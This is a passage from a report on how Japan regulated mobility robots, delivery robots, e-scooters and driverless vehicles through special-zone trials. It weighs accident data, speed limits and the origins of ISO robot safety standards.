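According to the mayor, the sensor already detects people outside the strip, but the vehicle has to ignore most of them. To avoid these collisions, it would have to react to anyone within 3.3 metres of its centre, a strip 6.6 metres wide. Hardly any path is that wide, and the vehicle would stop every time it met someone coming the other way. The police mentioned delivery robots whose lidar distinguishes people from kerbs and plants, but this doesn't solve the mayor's problem, because the vehicle needs to pass people without stopping. Nobody at the hearing suggested a system that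 predicts where each pedestrian is heading, which might work better than a fixed strip.

### Safe compared with what?

At the hearing on 28 August 2025, the police accepted that no machine can avoid everyone who steps out at close range, but they doubted that 3.4 metres counted as close range. The Japanese industrial standard for electric wheelchairs requires them to stop within 1.5 metres on flat ground from a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour. The police wanted pedestrians to be able to expect about the same stopping distance from the faster vehicle.

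The two distances measure different things. The 1.5 metres is a braking distance, and the mayor believed it excludes the distance travelled before the user brakes. At 6 kilometres an hour, a user who takes one second to react travels another 1.7 metres, for a total of about 3.2 metres. The 3.4 metres is where a crossing pedestrian must be for the automatic system to stop in time, and it depends on the width of the strip as well as the brakes. A fair comparison would count collisions when the same pedestrian crosses the path of each vehicle.

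Nakagawa, by then the panel's chair, compared the time available to avoid a collision at the two speeds. A vehicle covers 3 metres in about 1.1 seconds at 10 kilometres an hour and 1.8 seconds at 6. He doubted that a person steering a wheelchair could use the extra 0.7 seconds to avoid a collision that the automatic system could not. This may well be right for many riders, but speed also affects how hard the vehicle hits. At 10 kilometres an hour, a vehicle has almost 2.8 times the kinetic energy of one of the same weight at 6.

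Over the years the participants had judged the vehicle by at least three standards. In 2022 the police asked whether technology could do the work of an attendant. The digital attendant does well by that standard because it can stop the vehicle, while the city's attendants could only call out. In 2025 the police added the comparison with a wheelchair at 6 kilometres an hour, which is harder to meet. The panel preferred to compare the vehicle with what already uses pavements, including bicycles and electric scooters.

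The police responded to the last comparison that scooters and bicycles may use the pavement only if they do not obstruct pedestrians, and that whoever brings a vehicle onto the pavement bears more of the responsibility for safety. They added that police forces hear of fewer than ten accidents a year involving electric wheelchairs and similar vehicles. That figure could serve as a baseline if someone estimated how far people ride these vehicles. It may be incomplete, though, because these accidents do not legally count as traffic accidents.

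Noboru Koshizuka, a University of Tokyo professor who sits on the national council, thought the discussion was close to demanding zero risk. He argued that older people who find a 6 km/h vehicle too slow may instead ride a bicycle they can no longer control, which is more dangerous. This is plausible, and a regulator should count such risks, but he gave no figures for how many people would choose the bicycle.

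The city has evidence that riders dislike the present limit. It had run its sharing service as a trial since February 2024 and counted 561 uses in three periods. Of 323 users who answered a question about speed, 59% found the vehicle slow and 32% found it about right. In a smaller group of 132, about half wanted 10 kilometres an hour, and 28% wanted 15 or 20. These answers came only from riders, so they do not show how pedestrians would feel about a faster service. For trials without attendants, the police want the city to survey pedestrians as well.

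### Who sets the goalposts?

The city's main complaint in 2025 was that the police had raised new issues and conditions during and after trials, so the city never knew beforehand what it had to achieve. It asked how much testing, and with what results, would allow it to continue without an attendant, and then without a permit. The agency's representative gave no figure. He said that his staff were experts in law, not technology, and would need to discuss with engineers what was possible.

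Ochiai proposed that the city, the police and the Cabinet Office agree on the test and on what would count as a good result before it began. The police accepted this, and Nakagawa asked the Cabinet Office to mediate. This should have happened years earlier. Agreeing on the target in advance keeps the city from wasting money on a trial that cannot satisfy the police and makes a refusal easier to defend.

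The disadvantage of a fixed target is that it can omit hazards nobody had thought of before the trials. The problem with people crossing from the side became clear only on closed ground, and the police would have been wrong to ignore it just because it was not on an earlier list. An agreement could allow for this by stating what sort of new finding would reopen the question. Nakagawa himself acknowledged that it is difficult to set precise conditions for an experiment in a public place, where the organisers control so little.

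In the city's next trial, planned for about 20 days in October and November 2025, 40 people from four age groups would each ride a Yamaha prototype for two hours, together covering about 480 kilometres. They would ride on about 5 kilometres of pedestrian deck, with a human attendant following on a bicycle or similar vehicle. The city planned to record how the digital attendant behaved, along with near misses and any accidents. The police also asked for the number of emergency stops and for data on whether the satellite limit and the warnings worked.

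These records would be more useful than most of the earlier ones because they would show how the automatic system handles ordinary pedestrians. Many needless stops would suggest that the strip is already too wide for a busy path. But the riders would again have an attendant and a broad path, both of which the police had questioned since 2021. A good result would support a trial on the decks without attendants, but it would be weak evidence for narrow streets, though the satellite limit is supposed to hold the vehicle to 6 there.

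The police were ready to let this attended trial go ahead while they kept discussing improvements to the vehicle, but they did not agree to a date for removing the attendant. The national council had set the official aim in June 2025, and the Cabinet Office restated it for the hearing. The aim was to allow riding at 10 kilometres an hour without an attendant or individual permit, on the types of road and in the ways that trials had shown to be safe.

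That had not happened by the following spring. A March 2026 report for NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds technology development, still gave the legal limit as 6 kilometres an hour and described work on the requirements for raising it. The city's status paper of 27 May 2026 listed the road trial and the speed reform among its future steps and included no trial results. The city planned to launch the full sharing service in October 2026, with parking places on public roads under a separate exemption.

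## How did delivery robots, electric scooters and driverless vehicles reach national law in Japan?

In April 2022, while Tsukuba's dispute over 10 km/h was still unresolved, the Japanese parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to cover three other kinds of machine. The amendment allowed delivery robots to use pavements at up to 6 km/h. Anyone aged 16 or over could ride a slow electric scooter without a driving licence. Driverless vehicles could operate if a prefecture's public safety commission approved.

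Developers tested all three technologies before they reached national law, but the trials contributed something different in each case. Police learned from the delivery robot trials what the robots could not yet do alone. The driverless vehicle trials in the town of Eiheiji produced the service that later became the first to get approval. For scooters, the best-documented test before the reform gave reason to doubt the most disputed change, the end of the licence requirement.

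### A bill with a deadline

The government's economic policy set the timetable for robots and scooters. In July 2020, the Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform, which advises the prime minister, called for scooter trials and a review of the rules, according to the National Police Agency's slides for a May 2025 hearing. The agency convened an expert panel in July 2020, and it met until November 2021.

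Before the panel had finished, the Cabinet told ministries in its June 2021 growth plan to submit bills for delivery robots and electric scooters as early as possible that fiscal year. The plan tied the scooter reform to the results of trials. It gave contactless delivery during the pandemic as the reason for acting on delivery robots, and mentioned no trial results for them.

The panel sorted the machines by size and top speed. Under its interim scheme, as the police outlined it, a machine the size of an electric wheelchair would be classed as a pedestrian, with a speed limit somewhere between 6 and 10 km/h. A machine the size of a bicycle would use the carriageway at up to 15 or 20 km/h, and anything faster would still be classed as a moped.

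These limits came from the rules for vehicles already on the road. This was sensible because the public and the police have long experience of wheelchairs and bicycles, but it meant the trials had little influence on the numbers. The 6 km/h limit, for example, already applied to electric wheelchairs.

### What the robot trials told the police

Transport ministry slides from July 2020 show that companies were still testing delivery robots mainly on university campuses and similar sites. Trials on public roads followed in many places under road-use permits, usually with a person walking beside the robot, a person watching from a distance, or both. Lawmakers had to decide which of these people the new law would require for an everyday service.

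At the September 2021 hearing on Tsukuba's proposals, the police said they had been collecting information on trials around the country and had found no company whose robot could travel safely on roads without human involvement. At least in an emergency, someone had to take over remotely. The police therefore planned a law that assumed a remote operator but did not require an attendant on the spot, according to the minutes.

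Tsukuba's mayor disagreed, pointing to robots in the Tsukuba Challenge that stopped for obstacles, restarted by themselves and completed every task on the course. People still monitored the robots, but he thought the technology no longer required it. The police had understood that such robots could not restart after stopping, and invited the city to explain if it had one that could.

The mayor and the police disagreed partly because the mayor was describing research and the police were describing what companies could put on the street. The mayor conceded that the technology was not yet in products. Finishing a contest course also shows only that a robot can succeed, not how often it would fail over a year of deliveries. The police had the better case for keeping the remote operator, though their evidence was a survey of what developers could do rather than a measured failure rate.

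Remote operation is the clearest contribution of the robot trials to the law, in which Parliament created a class of "small remotely operated vehicles". The trials had less influence on the rest of the scheme, because the Cabinet's plan already stated that the robots would not count as road transport vehicles, that operators would notify the authorities of their contact details and service area, and that officials could act against unsafe operators. The plan left detailed safety standards to the industry.

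Companies wanted the law because they were short of workers. The Star's *Japan rolls out 'humble and lovable' delivery robots* reported that Panasonic was testing a robot in Fujisawa, near Tokyo, when the rules took effect in April 2023, and that businesses hoped the experiment would ease labour shortages and rural isolation. An economy ministry working group later cited forecasts that Japan would lack about 240,000 drivers in 2027 and be unable to deliver about 34% of its freight in 2030. These forecasts explain why the government wanted delivery robots, but they aren't evidence that the robots are safe.

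In July 2024, fifteen months after the rules took effect, the ministry set up the working group to consider larger and faster robots, which some other countries were already trying or using. The consultancy PwC then surveyed 800 people about such robots, using computer-generated footage, and interviewed specialists in transport, law and disability. The ministry also subsidised trials by Toyota Conic Pro, Panasonic and Rakuten, according to PwC's report to a public-private council in May 2026. The trials are needed to show whether a faster robot stops in time, because the survey can measure only whether people would tolerate one.

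### The scooter licence test

Before the reform, an electric scooter was legally a moped, so the rider needed a licence and a helmet and had to use the carriageway. Companies that wanted to rent out scooters therefore sought company-level exemptions to run trials, and formed a trade body, the Micromobility Promotion Council, to write safety rules. Its chairman, Daiki Okai, who runs the scooter company Luup, explained at the May 2025 hearing that the council was also founded to bring the vehicles to market.

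Street trials could provide little evidence about riders without a licence, because the law still required one on public roads. The police therefore ran a test at a driving licence centre in Saitama in January and February 2021. According to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *"No License Required" for Electric Kick Scooters based on the Experimental Results*, they recruited 100 people who had never ridden a scooter, half of whom had a driving licence, and spread them evenly over five age groups. Each person rode a test course while examiners scored them on 18 items.

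Riders without a licence averaged about 70 violations, against about 27 for those with one. The gap was small at ages 16 and 17, but nearly fourfold at 18 and 19 and among people of 60 and over. These items showed some of the largest differences:

| Violation | Licensed riders (total score) | Unlicensed riders (total score) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop where required | 347 | 1,337 |
| Ignoring traffic signals | 176 | 541 |
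| Riding on the wrong side | 64 | 235 |
| Failing to protect pedestrians | 44 | 84 |

The panel nevertheless saw no need for a licence. It recommended a minimum age and wanted companies that sell or rent scooters to teach people the rules.

Letting people ride scooters without a licence is easier to defend than it looks. Most of the violations in the table concern knowledge of the rules, which a short class might teach, and cyclists ride at similar speeds without a licence. The test, as FRIDAY DIGITAL describes it, had no comparison group of unlicensed people cycling the same route. If such a group had made just as many mistakes, the case for a scooter licence would have been weak.

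The panel also left the speed limit undecided. In April 2021 Jiji Press reported an interim limit of 15 km/h for scooters, but the final law allows 20. Both figures fall within the range the police gave for ordinary cyclists, but a scooter has almost 1.8 times as much kinetic energy at 20 km/h as at 15, so a good safety record at the lower speed would not have shown that the higher one was safe.

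The law only requires companies to make an effort to educate riders, but the sharing companies don't let people ride until they get a perfect score on a quiz that the police have vetted. The companies later lengthened the quiz from 10 questions to 14 and made existing users retake it.

### Accidents after July 2023

The new scooter rules took effect on 1 July 2023. Over the next six months there were 85 accidents, which injured 86 people. *Japan's e-scooter accidents jump 6-fold after easing of rules* compares this with 88 accidents in the previous 41 months of records. Later police figures, including those in the Cabinet Office's traffic safety white paper of June 2026, continue the series:

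| Period | Accidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 41 months from January 2020, under the old rules | 88 | 2.1 |
| July to December 2023 | 85 | 14.2 |
| 2024 | 338 | 28.2 |
| 2025 | 386 | 32.2 |

Much of the rise in accidents must come from more people riding, but it is hard to say how much. After the change, accidents per month rose more than sixfold, while monthly downloads of Luup's app rose two- to threefold. Riding probably grew faster than monthly downloads, because somebody who downloads the app in July may still be riding in December. The two- to threefold rise in accidents per download therefore probably overstates any increase in danger per user.

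The evidence for 2024 is better because the two largest sharing companies gave the police their fleet sizes and the distances ridden. The number of scooters kept rising, while the distance ridden rose and fell with the seasons, roughly in step with accidents. The police provisionally counted 47 accidents for January and February 2025, about a fifth more than a year earlier. Total downloads of one large company's app grew by 78% between March 2024 and February 2025. The police concluded that accidents had not surged relative to use, but warned that two years of data were too little for a firm judgement.

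Without figures for the distance ridden in 2025, nobody can tell whether that year's 14% rise in accidents came from riskier riding or more riding. Collisions with cars and other four-wheeled vehicles grew from 114 to 168, while accidents involving only the scooter fell from 100 to 87. Tokyo had 280 of the year's accidents, up from 244, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *特定小型原動機付自転車の交通事故発生状況（令和７年中）* (2026).

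In 2024, 10.0% of the people hurt in scooter accidents died or were seriously injured, almost the same as the 10.4% for bicycle accidents. Pedestrians were the other party in 15% of scooter accidents, compared with 5% of bicycle accidents. But 90% of the scooters in accidents were rentals, and 72% of the accidents happened in Tokyo, where crowded streets bring riders and pedestrians together. The police acknowledged that they did not yet have the data for a fair comparison.

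Drink-riding is a clearer problem. Riders had been drinking in 15.1% of scooter accidents, compared with 0.6% for bicycles and 0.5% for mopeds. About seven in ten of these accidents happened between midnight and 6 a.m., when trains are not running. The Saitama test could not have revealed this, because the problem depended on who would rent a scooter after a night out. Some of the rule-breaking was predictable from the test. Of the 41,246 violations police recorded in 2024, 60% were for riding in the wrong part of the road, including on pavements and against the traffic, and 24% were for ignoring signals. However, intensive enforcement raised the total, and the figures do not separate riders with and without a licence.

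Open sale also brought scooters that did not meet the standards, a problem that trials with a company's own fleet would probably miss. When manufacturers first submitted scooters for the transport ministry's voluntary check, more than half of the models failed on some point. The ministry later tested 46 suspicious-looking models sold online, and 20 failed.

The government could have prepared better for this stage by requiring the sharing companies to report distances from the first day. This would have put little burden on them, as they already track their scooters by satellite. The police had records of accidents and the companies had records of distances, but participants at the May 2025 hearing were still discussing how to combine them. Takafumi Ochiai, who chaired the hearing, asked the police to evaluate the rules in fiscal 2026, three years after they took effect. The police would not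 commit to a three-year review because they could not say when they would have enough data.

### Eiheiji's driverless carts

Driverless vehicles reached national law through a longer official plan. According to the Digital Agency's timeline, the government allowed trials of remotely operated vehicles on public roads in 2017, published an outline of the legal changes in 2018, and amended the law in 2019 and again in 2022. The 2019 change allowed Level 3 driving, in which the system drives but a person must take over when prompted. The 2022 change allowed Level 4, in which the system handles every situation itself within set conditions.

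Eiheiji, a town of about 18,000 people in Fukui Prefecture, was the first place to use the Level 4 rules. The government had picked it as one of four trial sites from 33 applicants, according to the town's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023). The vehicles' route follows a disused railway line, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists, to a famous Zen temple. The path suited the trials because it crosses little ordinary traffic, according to a transport ministry profile of the town.

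The developers removed people from the vehicle in stages. They ran continuous trials of one month and then seven months. In December 2020 the town began a paid trial service in which one remote operator looked after three electric carts, each with an attendant in the back seat. The carts began running at Level 3 without a driver or attendant in March 2021, and the prefecture's public safety commission approved Level 4 operation on 11 May 2023.

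The approved conditions, which METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023) sets out, are narrow:

- The carts may use only about 2 kilometres of the path, where they follow a guide wire in the ground.
- They may not exceed 12 km/h.
- They may not run in heavy rain, snow, dense fog or darkness if they could not detect pedestrians.
- The surface must not be icy, and no emergency vehicle may be on the route.

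The Level 3 approval of March 2021 had the same conditions. After two more years of work, the system itself had to respond to problems instead of the remote operator, but the carts could not go any faster or further. The permission matched the evidence well, because the carts could carry passengers only where the developers had tested them for years. The national law also does not rely on Eiheiji's results holding elsewhere, since another operator has to apply for its own route and conditions.

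Deadlines shaped the project from the start. The government had promised an unmanned service by about 2020, and NLI Research Institute (2021) considers Eiheiji to have met that target in March 2021. The next target was a Level 4 service in fiscal 2022, a date the organisers included in the project's title (economy ministry project report, June 2023). The transport ministry approved the Level 4 system on 30 March 2023, the day before the fiscal year ended. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered as well as the test results, though it does not prove that officials lowered their standards.

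It is also hard to show that Eiheiji caused the 2022 law. The government had planned the legal changes since 2018 and supported several regional projects, so it might well have passed the same law without Eiheiji. The project's contribution is easier to see in the first approval, where it gave officials a real vehicle to try the new procedure on.

The service began on 21 May 2023. By 30 October officials had suspended it after a minor accident with a parked bicycle, as NDTV's *Japan's First Fully Self-Driving Vehicle Project Suspended After Accident* (2023) reported. The setting matters more than the damage because a parked bicycle is an ordinary object on a cycle path, and none of the approved conditions excluded one. Years of trials on the same 2 kilometres had not prevented the collision. In May 2026 the police still used Eiheiji as an example in their slides on automated driving.

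### Unmanned tractors in Tokachi

The same questions have come up again with farm machinery. In Tokachi, a farming region in Hokkaido, the number of farmers is falling each year and farms are getting larger, with an average of seven separate blocks of land each. Self-driving tractors can already work within a field, but a person has to drive them along the road to the next one. The region's 19 municipalities want a special zone where a tractor could travel with no one aboard, in convoy with a truck whose driver watches it and can stop it.

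The municipalities explained the plan at a government hearing on 28 May 2026. The tractor would follow a programmed route and stop for obstacles, as it does in the field. The municipalities suggested testing it at up to 10 km/h in daylight, with at least 300 metres of visibility and no more than 10 millimetres of rain. They asked the government to treat the truck driver as if he were sitting in the tractor, which would legally put the tractor at Level 2, where the machine assists a human driver. A Level 4 permit requires details of routes and times, which farmers change according to the weather and the crop. The municipalities also feared that a tractor built for Level 4 would cost too much.

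The transport ministry and the police read the proposal differently. The ministry accepted it as a Level 2 proposal and thought that a trial under relaxed vehicle standards could lead straight into everyday use. The police replied that Level 2 by definition needs a driver in the vehicle. They instead offered a "simplified Level 4", with help from officials and less paperwork. The tractor would run with no one on board on quiet straight roads, and a person would drive it through junctions until the technology improved. Farmers need both authorities to agree, so the choice of category could determine whether the scheme is practical.

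Kubota, one of three tractor makers at the hearing, said that no one had tested such a convoy and that it could not say how safe one would be. A trial could measure fairly simple things, such as how long the truck driver takes to notice a hazard near the tractor, how far the tractor then travels, and what it does if the radio link fails. At 10 km/h, the tractor covers almost 3 metres a second.

Ochiai asked the police what the makers would have to demonstrate. The police representative answered that the tractor must obey the Road Traffic Act, and that the details would emerge from one experiment after another. Masayuki Nakagawa, who chaired the hearing, said some local governments with special zones had complained about this approach. They said officials kept adding demands to trials that had no plan, so they could not see how the trials would end.

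The police could have named the hazards that worried them even for a machine that nobody had tried on the road, and its makers could have designed the first trial around those hazards.

Nakagawa asked the ministries to start drafting the exemption during the trials. Starting then would give the makers a reason to invest and could spare Tokachi a ten-year wait like Tsukuba's. It would also risk committing the ministries to the exemption before the trials are finished, much as the Cabinet set the date for a scooter bill in 2021 before the panel had finished its work. The ministries can reduce that risk by agreeing now on which trial results would make them drop the exemption.

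## Did the zones produce safety standards?

The zones mostly did not produce safety standards. A laboratory project that the Japanese government funded from 2009 contributed much to ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for robots that work close to people. The project's test centre was in Tsukuba, but its work was separate from the mobility robot trials in the same city. Its engineers chose their tests from a list of known machine hazards, and they were testing robots at the centre before the first trial ride in June 2011.

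The street trials may still have had some influence, because some of the same organisations took part in both. They also exposed hazards that a laboratory could easily have missed.

### How a safety standard works

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards drafted by committees of national experts. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires it. ISO 13482 covers three types of "personal care robot": those that move around doing tasks, those that people wear, and those that carry a person. It excludes toys, robots that can travel faster than 20 km/h, and industrial, medical and military robots.

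Under ISO 13482, a manufacturer lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each. It then reduces the risks through safer design first, then safeguards, then information for users, which is the same order that makers of factory robots follow. Finally, it tests whether the measures work. The standard contains few numerical limits, so much depends on the manufacturer's judgement.

To make these judgements more consistent, Japan's occupational safety institute wrote templates for scoring risks, which NEDO included in its 2014 record of the project. One template covers an air-powered suit that helps its wearer stand up. During an inspection, a pressurised hose might come loose and hit someone in the eye. The template adds up scores for exposure, probability and difficulty of avoiding harm, then multiplies the total by a score for severity:

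| Protective measure | Severity | Exposure | Probability | Difficulty of avoidance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Check valve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Hose tied down | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Safety glasses deal with the risk that remains, so the manufacturer has to tell users to wear them.

These scores are rough. The probability score of 2 is an engineer's estimate, and records of how often hoses come loose in use would make it more reliable. Trials outside the laboratory could contribute most at this step, because a list of hazards doesn't show how often each one occurs.

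The tests are much more exact. To check for electric shock, engineers probe the robot with a model finger, pressing with 10 newtons of force where a part might give way. They then stick metal foil to the casing and measure the current that would leak into a person's hand. The limit is 100 microamperes, and an ordinary electric wheelchair passed, leaking 67.5.

Safeguards that rely on electronics need further proof that the control system will not fail dangerously. Panasonic's engineers found the rules for this difficult to interpret. *Design and Evaluation of Rise Assisting Bed “Resyone®” based on ISO 13482* (Kume, Tsukada and Kawakami, 2015) also describes ISO 13482 as a conceptual standard without concrete values.

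### The project behind ISO 13482

NEDO spent 7.4 billion yen on the project over five fiscal years. It brought together research institutes, certifiers and companies including Panasonic, Toyota, Honda and the exoskeleton maker Cyberdyne. From the second year, they tested robots at the new safety centre in Tsukuba.

The engineers had no accident records because hardly anyone had sold such robots, so they picked the hazards that seemed relevant from an existing machine safety standard. They planned 18 tests, including ones for collisions, noise, stability, endurance and obstacle detection. Engadget's *Robot Safety Center opens up in Japan* reported that a similar number of tests were in place around the time the centre opened.

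The engineers revised the list after trying the tests on prototypes and similar machines, and after discussions in the ISO working group drafting the standard. They dropped a separate test of how well a robot follows its path, because other tests already measured this, and added a test for robot arms that might crush someone. To judge injuries, they used car safety data for collisions and published pain thresholds for crushing. NEDO's explanation of these choices does not mention trials on public roads.

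Project members submitted the draft of ISO 13482 and led the discussion, according to Cabinet Office slides on the project. *New JIS as Safety Standards for Robot Services Established* (2019), from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), also describes the standard as based on Japan's proposal. AIST took part in the project, so neither account is independent. The working group also built on ISO's existing standard for industrial robots. Still, Japan probably had considerable influence. By NEDO's account, Japanese delegates got the group to cover the kinds of robot that Japanese companies expected to sell.

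The Tsukuba street trials may have influenced this work informally, through engineers passing on what they learned there. AIST's Hirohisa Hirukawa led the project, and AIST slides published by the Cabinet Office show that the institute and Toyota both tried their own ride-on machines in the zone.

But in August 2011, outside reviewers thought the project needed more experience in real settings. They advised it to run trials there to discover safety requirements specific to these robots, and to propose legal changes such as special zones. NEDO replied in 2014 that the project had run trials in real environments. Honda, for example, had distributed 100 walking aids for a paid trial. Such trials may have improved the robots and the tests without any relaxation of traffic law.

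### The first certificates and the revision

Cyberdyne's wearable robot HAL received the first certificate on 27 February 2013, under a draft of the standard. ISO published the final version on 1 February 2014. Sixteen days later, Panasonic's Resyone bed and Daifuku's vehicle control system for warehouses received certificates under it.

The Japan Quality Assurance Organization, which certifies these robots, first examines the manufacturer's design process and risk assessment. It then checks the factory's quality control and the product, and returns later to see whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements.

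All three products came from companies in the project, and the certifier had designed the procedure as a member of the same project. The certificates are good evidence that the procedure was workable, but weaker evidence that it would stop a dangerous robot from an unfamiliar company.

Few robots were certified at first. The Cabinet Office slides report six certifications by 2015, and AIST's *Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards* later reported seven certified robots. AMED's *RT.ワークスが移動支援機器（屋外型）を発売開始・「ISO 13482」の認証取得* (2015) describes one of them, a powered outdoor walker that brakes automatically when the user lets go. The reviewers who evaluated the finished project for NEDO warned that proof of safety alone would not make robots widespread, and they wanted developers to pay more attention to users and workplaces.

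The centre still offers tests and advice. Manufacturers can send in a product and watch the tests by video, according to *Robot Safety Center*, the Japan Automobile Research Institute's services page. A laboratory's location hardly matters if it can reproduce the right conditions.

In 2020 ISO added a technical report on test methods for these robots. The report probably also resulted from the laboratory work, since the Japanese project had proposed methods to the same working group. According to ISO, the manufacturer still chooses which tests to run and how severe to make them, based on its own risk assessment.

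ISO is now revising the standard. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the final draft of a second edition as awaiting approval. The new edition extends the scope to commercial service robots. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic or carry people. If the final edition keeps these limits, it will not cover the kind of machine that people rode in Tsukuba.

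The Japan Robot Association (JARA) lists a 2016 national standard for some of those machines, ride-on robots that balance themselves like a Segway. The zone's influence is most plausible here, because the trials had used Segways for years and the government had extended the trials nationwide in 2015. But the subject and timing alone do not show that the drafters used the city's data.

### From a Japanese standard to ISO 31101

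ISO 31101 covers companies that operate robots. It was almost certainly developed from JIS Y 1001, a Japanese Industrial Standard published in 2019. AIST announced then that Japan would propose an international standard based on it. The proposal ISO received, listed in BSI's *Robotics*, had a similar title and the same purpose. ISO published ISO 31101 on 10 November 2023, and METI's *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023) credits Japan with leading the work.

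*A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots* (Nakabo, 2019) traces JIS Y 1001 to discussions among volunteers in an industry body. The volunteers worried that a robot could be safe as a machine and still cause harm if its operator managed it badly. ISO 31101 therefore requires operators to identify dangerous events, such as collisions, and likely causes, such as worn brakes. Operators must also train their staff and keep checking how well the service performs.

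The people who ran the street trials had plenty of relevant experience, such as training riders and watching for near misses. Some of this knowledge may have reached the volunteers, but AIST and METI mention no trial results when they explain the two standards. Their examples are mostly robots in places such as airports, restaurants and care homes. A management standard also needs less test data than a standard for machines, because it prescribes procedures instead of physical limits.

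### The Fukushima Robot Test Field

The Fukushima Robot Test Field has a better claim than the street zones to have produced technical guidance, but it is mainly a purpose-built test site. The government developed it to help revive the coast after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster, and it opened fully in March 2020. The main site covers about 50 hectares in Minamisoma. A second runway in Namie, about 13 kilometres away, allows long flights between the two sites.

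The facilities reproduce many places where robots might work, according to the Fukushima Innovation Coast Promotion Organization's *Fukushima Robot Test Field* (2026):

- an outdoor airfield, 150 by 80 metres, enclosed by a net 15 metres high;
- a wind tunnel that can produce gusts of 20 metres a second;
- a six-storey mock industrial plant that staff can fill with smoke or gas;
- a small townscape with houses, traffic lights and a crossroads;
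- a disaster area with mud, fallen trees, and soil slopes of 15 and 30 degrees.

Japan's Civil Aeronautics Act does not apply inside the net, so developers can fly at night or drop objects without applying for permission. As at Michigan's mock town, the enclosure removes the need to relax a rule.

By July 2025 the site had hosted 1,263 trials, and developers had carried out another 436 elsewhere, according to slides from the Fukushima Innovation Coast Promotion Organization. Drones accounted for 62% of use between fiscal 2019 and 2024, and land robots for about 13%. The site's results are therefore more informative about aircraft than about robots on pavements.

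Fukuoka's applicants had merely expected their findings to help with standards later. The planners in Fukushima had more definite advice to follow. In 2015 a government council recommended in its *New Robot Strategy* (2015) that results from such test fields should count towards deregulation, public purchasing and certification. The field's operator lists these documents among its achievements:

- guidelines and a training curriculum for inspecting industrial plants with drones (May 2020);
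- guidelines for coordinating drones and other aircraft after a disaster (April 2022);
- guidelines for assessing the risks of a drone flight (December 2022);
- a Japanese Industrial Standard for drone services (August 2024).

This is a respectable record for a site that opened in 2020, but only the last item is a formal standard, and the operator does not say which trials shaped it. The disaster guidelines are more clearly linked to testing. In a July 2026 talk on their revision, the Fukushima Innovation Coast Promotion Organization presented the drafting and the demonstration tests together. The revision also reflects experience outside the test site. It was among the plans in the government's 2024 drone roadmap, which drew on the response to the Noto Peninsula earthquake.

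The national research institute F-REI now owns the field, and the Fukushima Innovation Coast Promotion Organization runs it under contract. F-REI plans to use it to evaluate robots for harsh environments, including remote-controlled robots for dismantling nuclear reactors and powerful hydraulic robots for disaster sites (F-REI, 2026).

In June 2024 the government also gave Fukushima, along with Nagasaki, special-zone status for drone delivery. Operators there can apply for flights over inhabited areas one area at a time, and can fly several drones in the same area at once. Fukushima supported its case with the more than 1,100 trials at the test field. Starting at the test field makes sense, because developers can find the more obvious faults behind a net before they fly over people's homes.

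### Why laboratory tests become standards more easily

A standard test has to give about the same result when another laboratory repeats it, so the drafters need to fix the conditions, the measurement and usually a pass mark. For example, ISO 13482 requires a robot to be quiet enough that nobody needs ear protection, but does not specify how to measure the noise. The project's engineers adapted a method for testing cars. The robot drives past microphones on a 10-metre track inside sound-absorbing tents. Another laboratory could build the same track, but it could not reproduce the conditions of a trial on a Tsukuba pavement.

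Engineers at a closed site can also create dangerous situations on purpose. *A one-of-a-kind testing field*, a profile by CLAIR, Japan's association of local authorities for international relations, describes a test in Fukushima in which unmanned aircraft avoided a manned helicopter at a relative speed of 100 km/h. Police would not approve an equivalent test on a busy pavement. Organisers of street trials try to prevent collisions, so they learn little about a robot's limits from a successful trial. Even in Tsukuba, the developers discovered on closed ground that their vehicle could hit someone crossing from the side.

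The project's institutes also had access to designs from several competing companies under confidentiality agreements, which helped them develop tests that suited more than one product. A company demonstrating its own robot on a street mainly needs to show that the robot works, and has little reason to develop tests for its competitors' robots.

### What a laboratory can miss

In a laboratory, researchers can test only for hazards that someone has thought of. Street trials revealed others, such as the bumpy slope where WABIAN-2R fell and the buildings that blocked a radio link in Kansai.

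AIST's engineers tried to widen the range of hazards with a computer simulation. They produced 155 scenes of robot accidents, such as a robot skidding on a bath mat or hitting a child running out in a park. Four of the project's developers answered a survey about the finished simulator and generally found it useful. But one comment was that it showed little beyond falls and collisions, and another was that it could not estimate how often accidents happen, because someone first had to enter the frequencies. A third was a request for a database of real accidents, which might be useful even without the simulator.

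The certifier's staff had similarly concluded that standards for household appliances contain specific limits because manufacturers have a long history of accidents to learn from. Robot makers had no such history, so they had to rely on their own risk assessments. This lack of accident history is the best argument for using street trials as a source of standards, but only if the organisers record the speed, distance, angle and surface in each near miss. A laboratory needs those details to reproduce the event, and a total of kilometres without an accident does not include them.

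Ordinary use could also supply useful figures. When the project's engineers designed a test of how well robots withstand knocks, they struggled to decide how hard the knocks should be, because robots vary so much. Motion sensors on the Segways in Tsukuba could have measured the jolts from kerbs and uneven paving over thousands of kilometres, which would have given the engineers realistic values for at least one type of machine.

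## What did bounded trials in other countries produce?

Trials outside Japan also gave developers room to test, but few led to rules clearly based on the results. Twelve years after Italy's best-known street trial, a company still needed a temporary exemption to run delivery robots in Milan. The American aviation regulator collected records of thousands of drone flights but made little direct use of them. Regulators of self-driving cars probably learned most from two crashes, one in Arizona and one in San Francisco.

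What a trial can contribute depends largely on its boundary, what the organisers had to report and who could read the reports. These arrangements differed more between countries than the machines did.

### Refuse robots in Peccioli

In the summer of 2010, two robots called DustCart collected household rubbish in Peccioli, a small medieval town in Tuscany. When a resident requested a robot, it came to the door, took the bag and carried it to a discharge site. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011), who took part in the trial, describe Peccioli as one of the first towns where a robot performed a public service instead of giving a demonstration.

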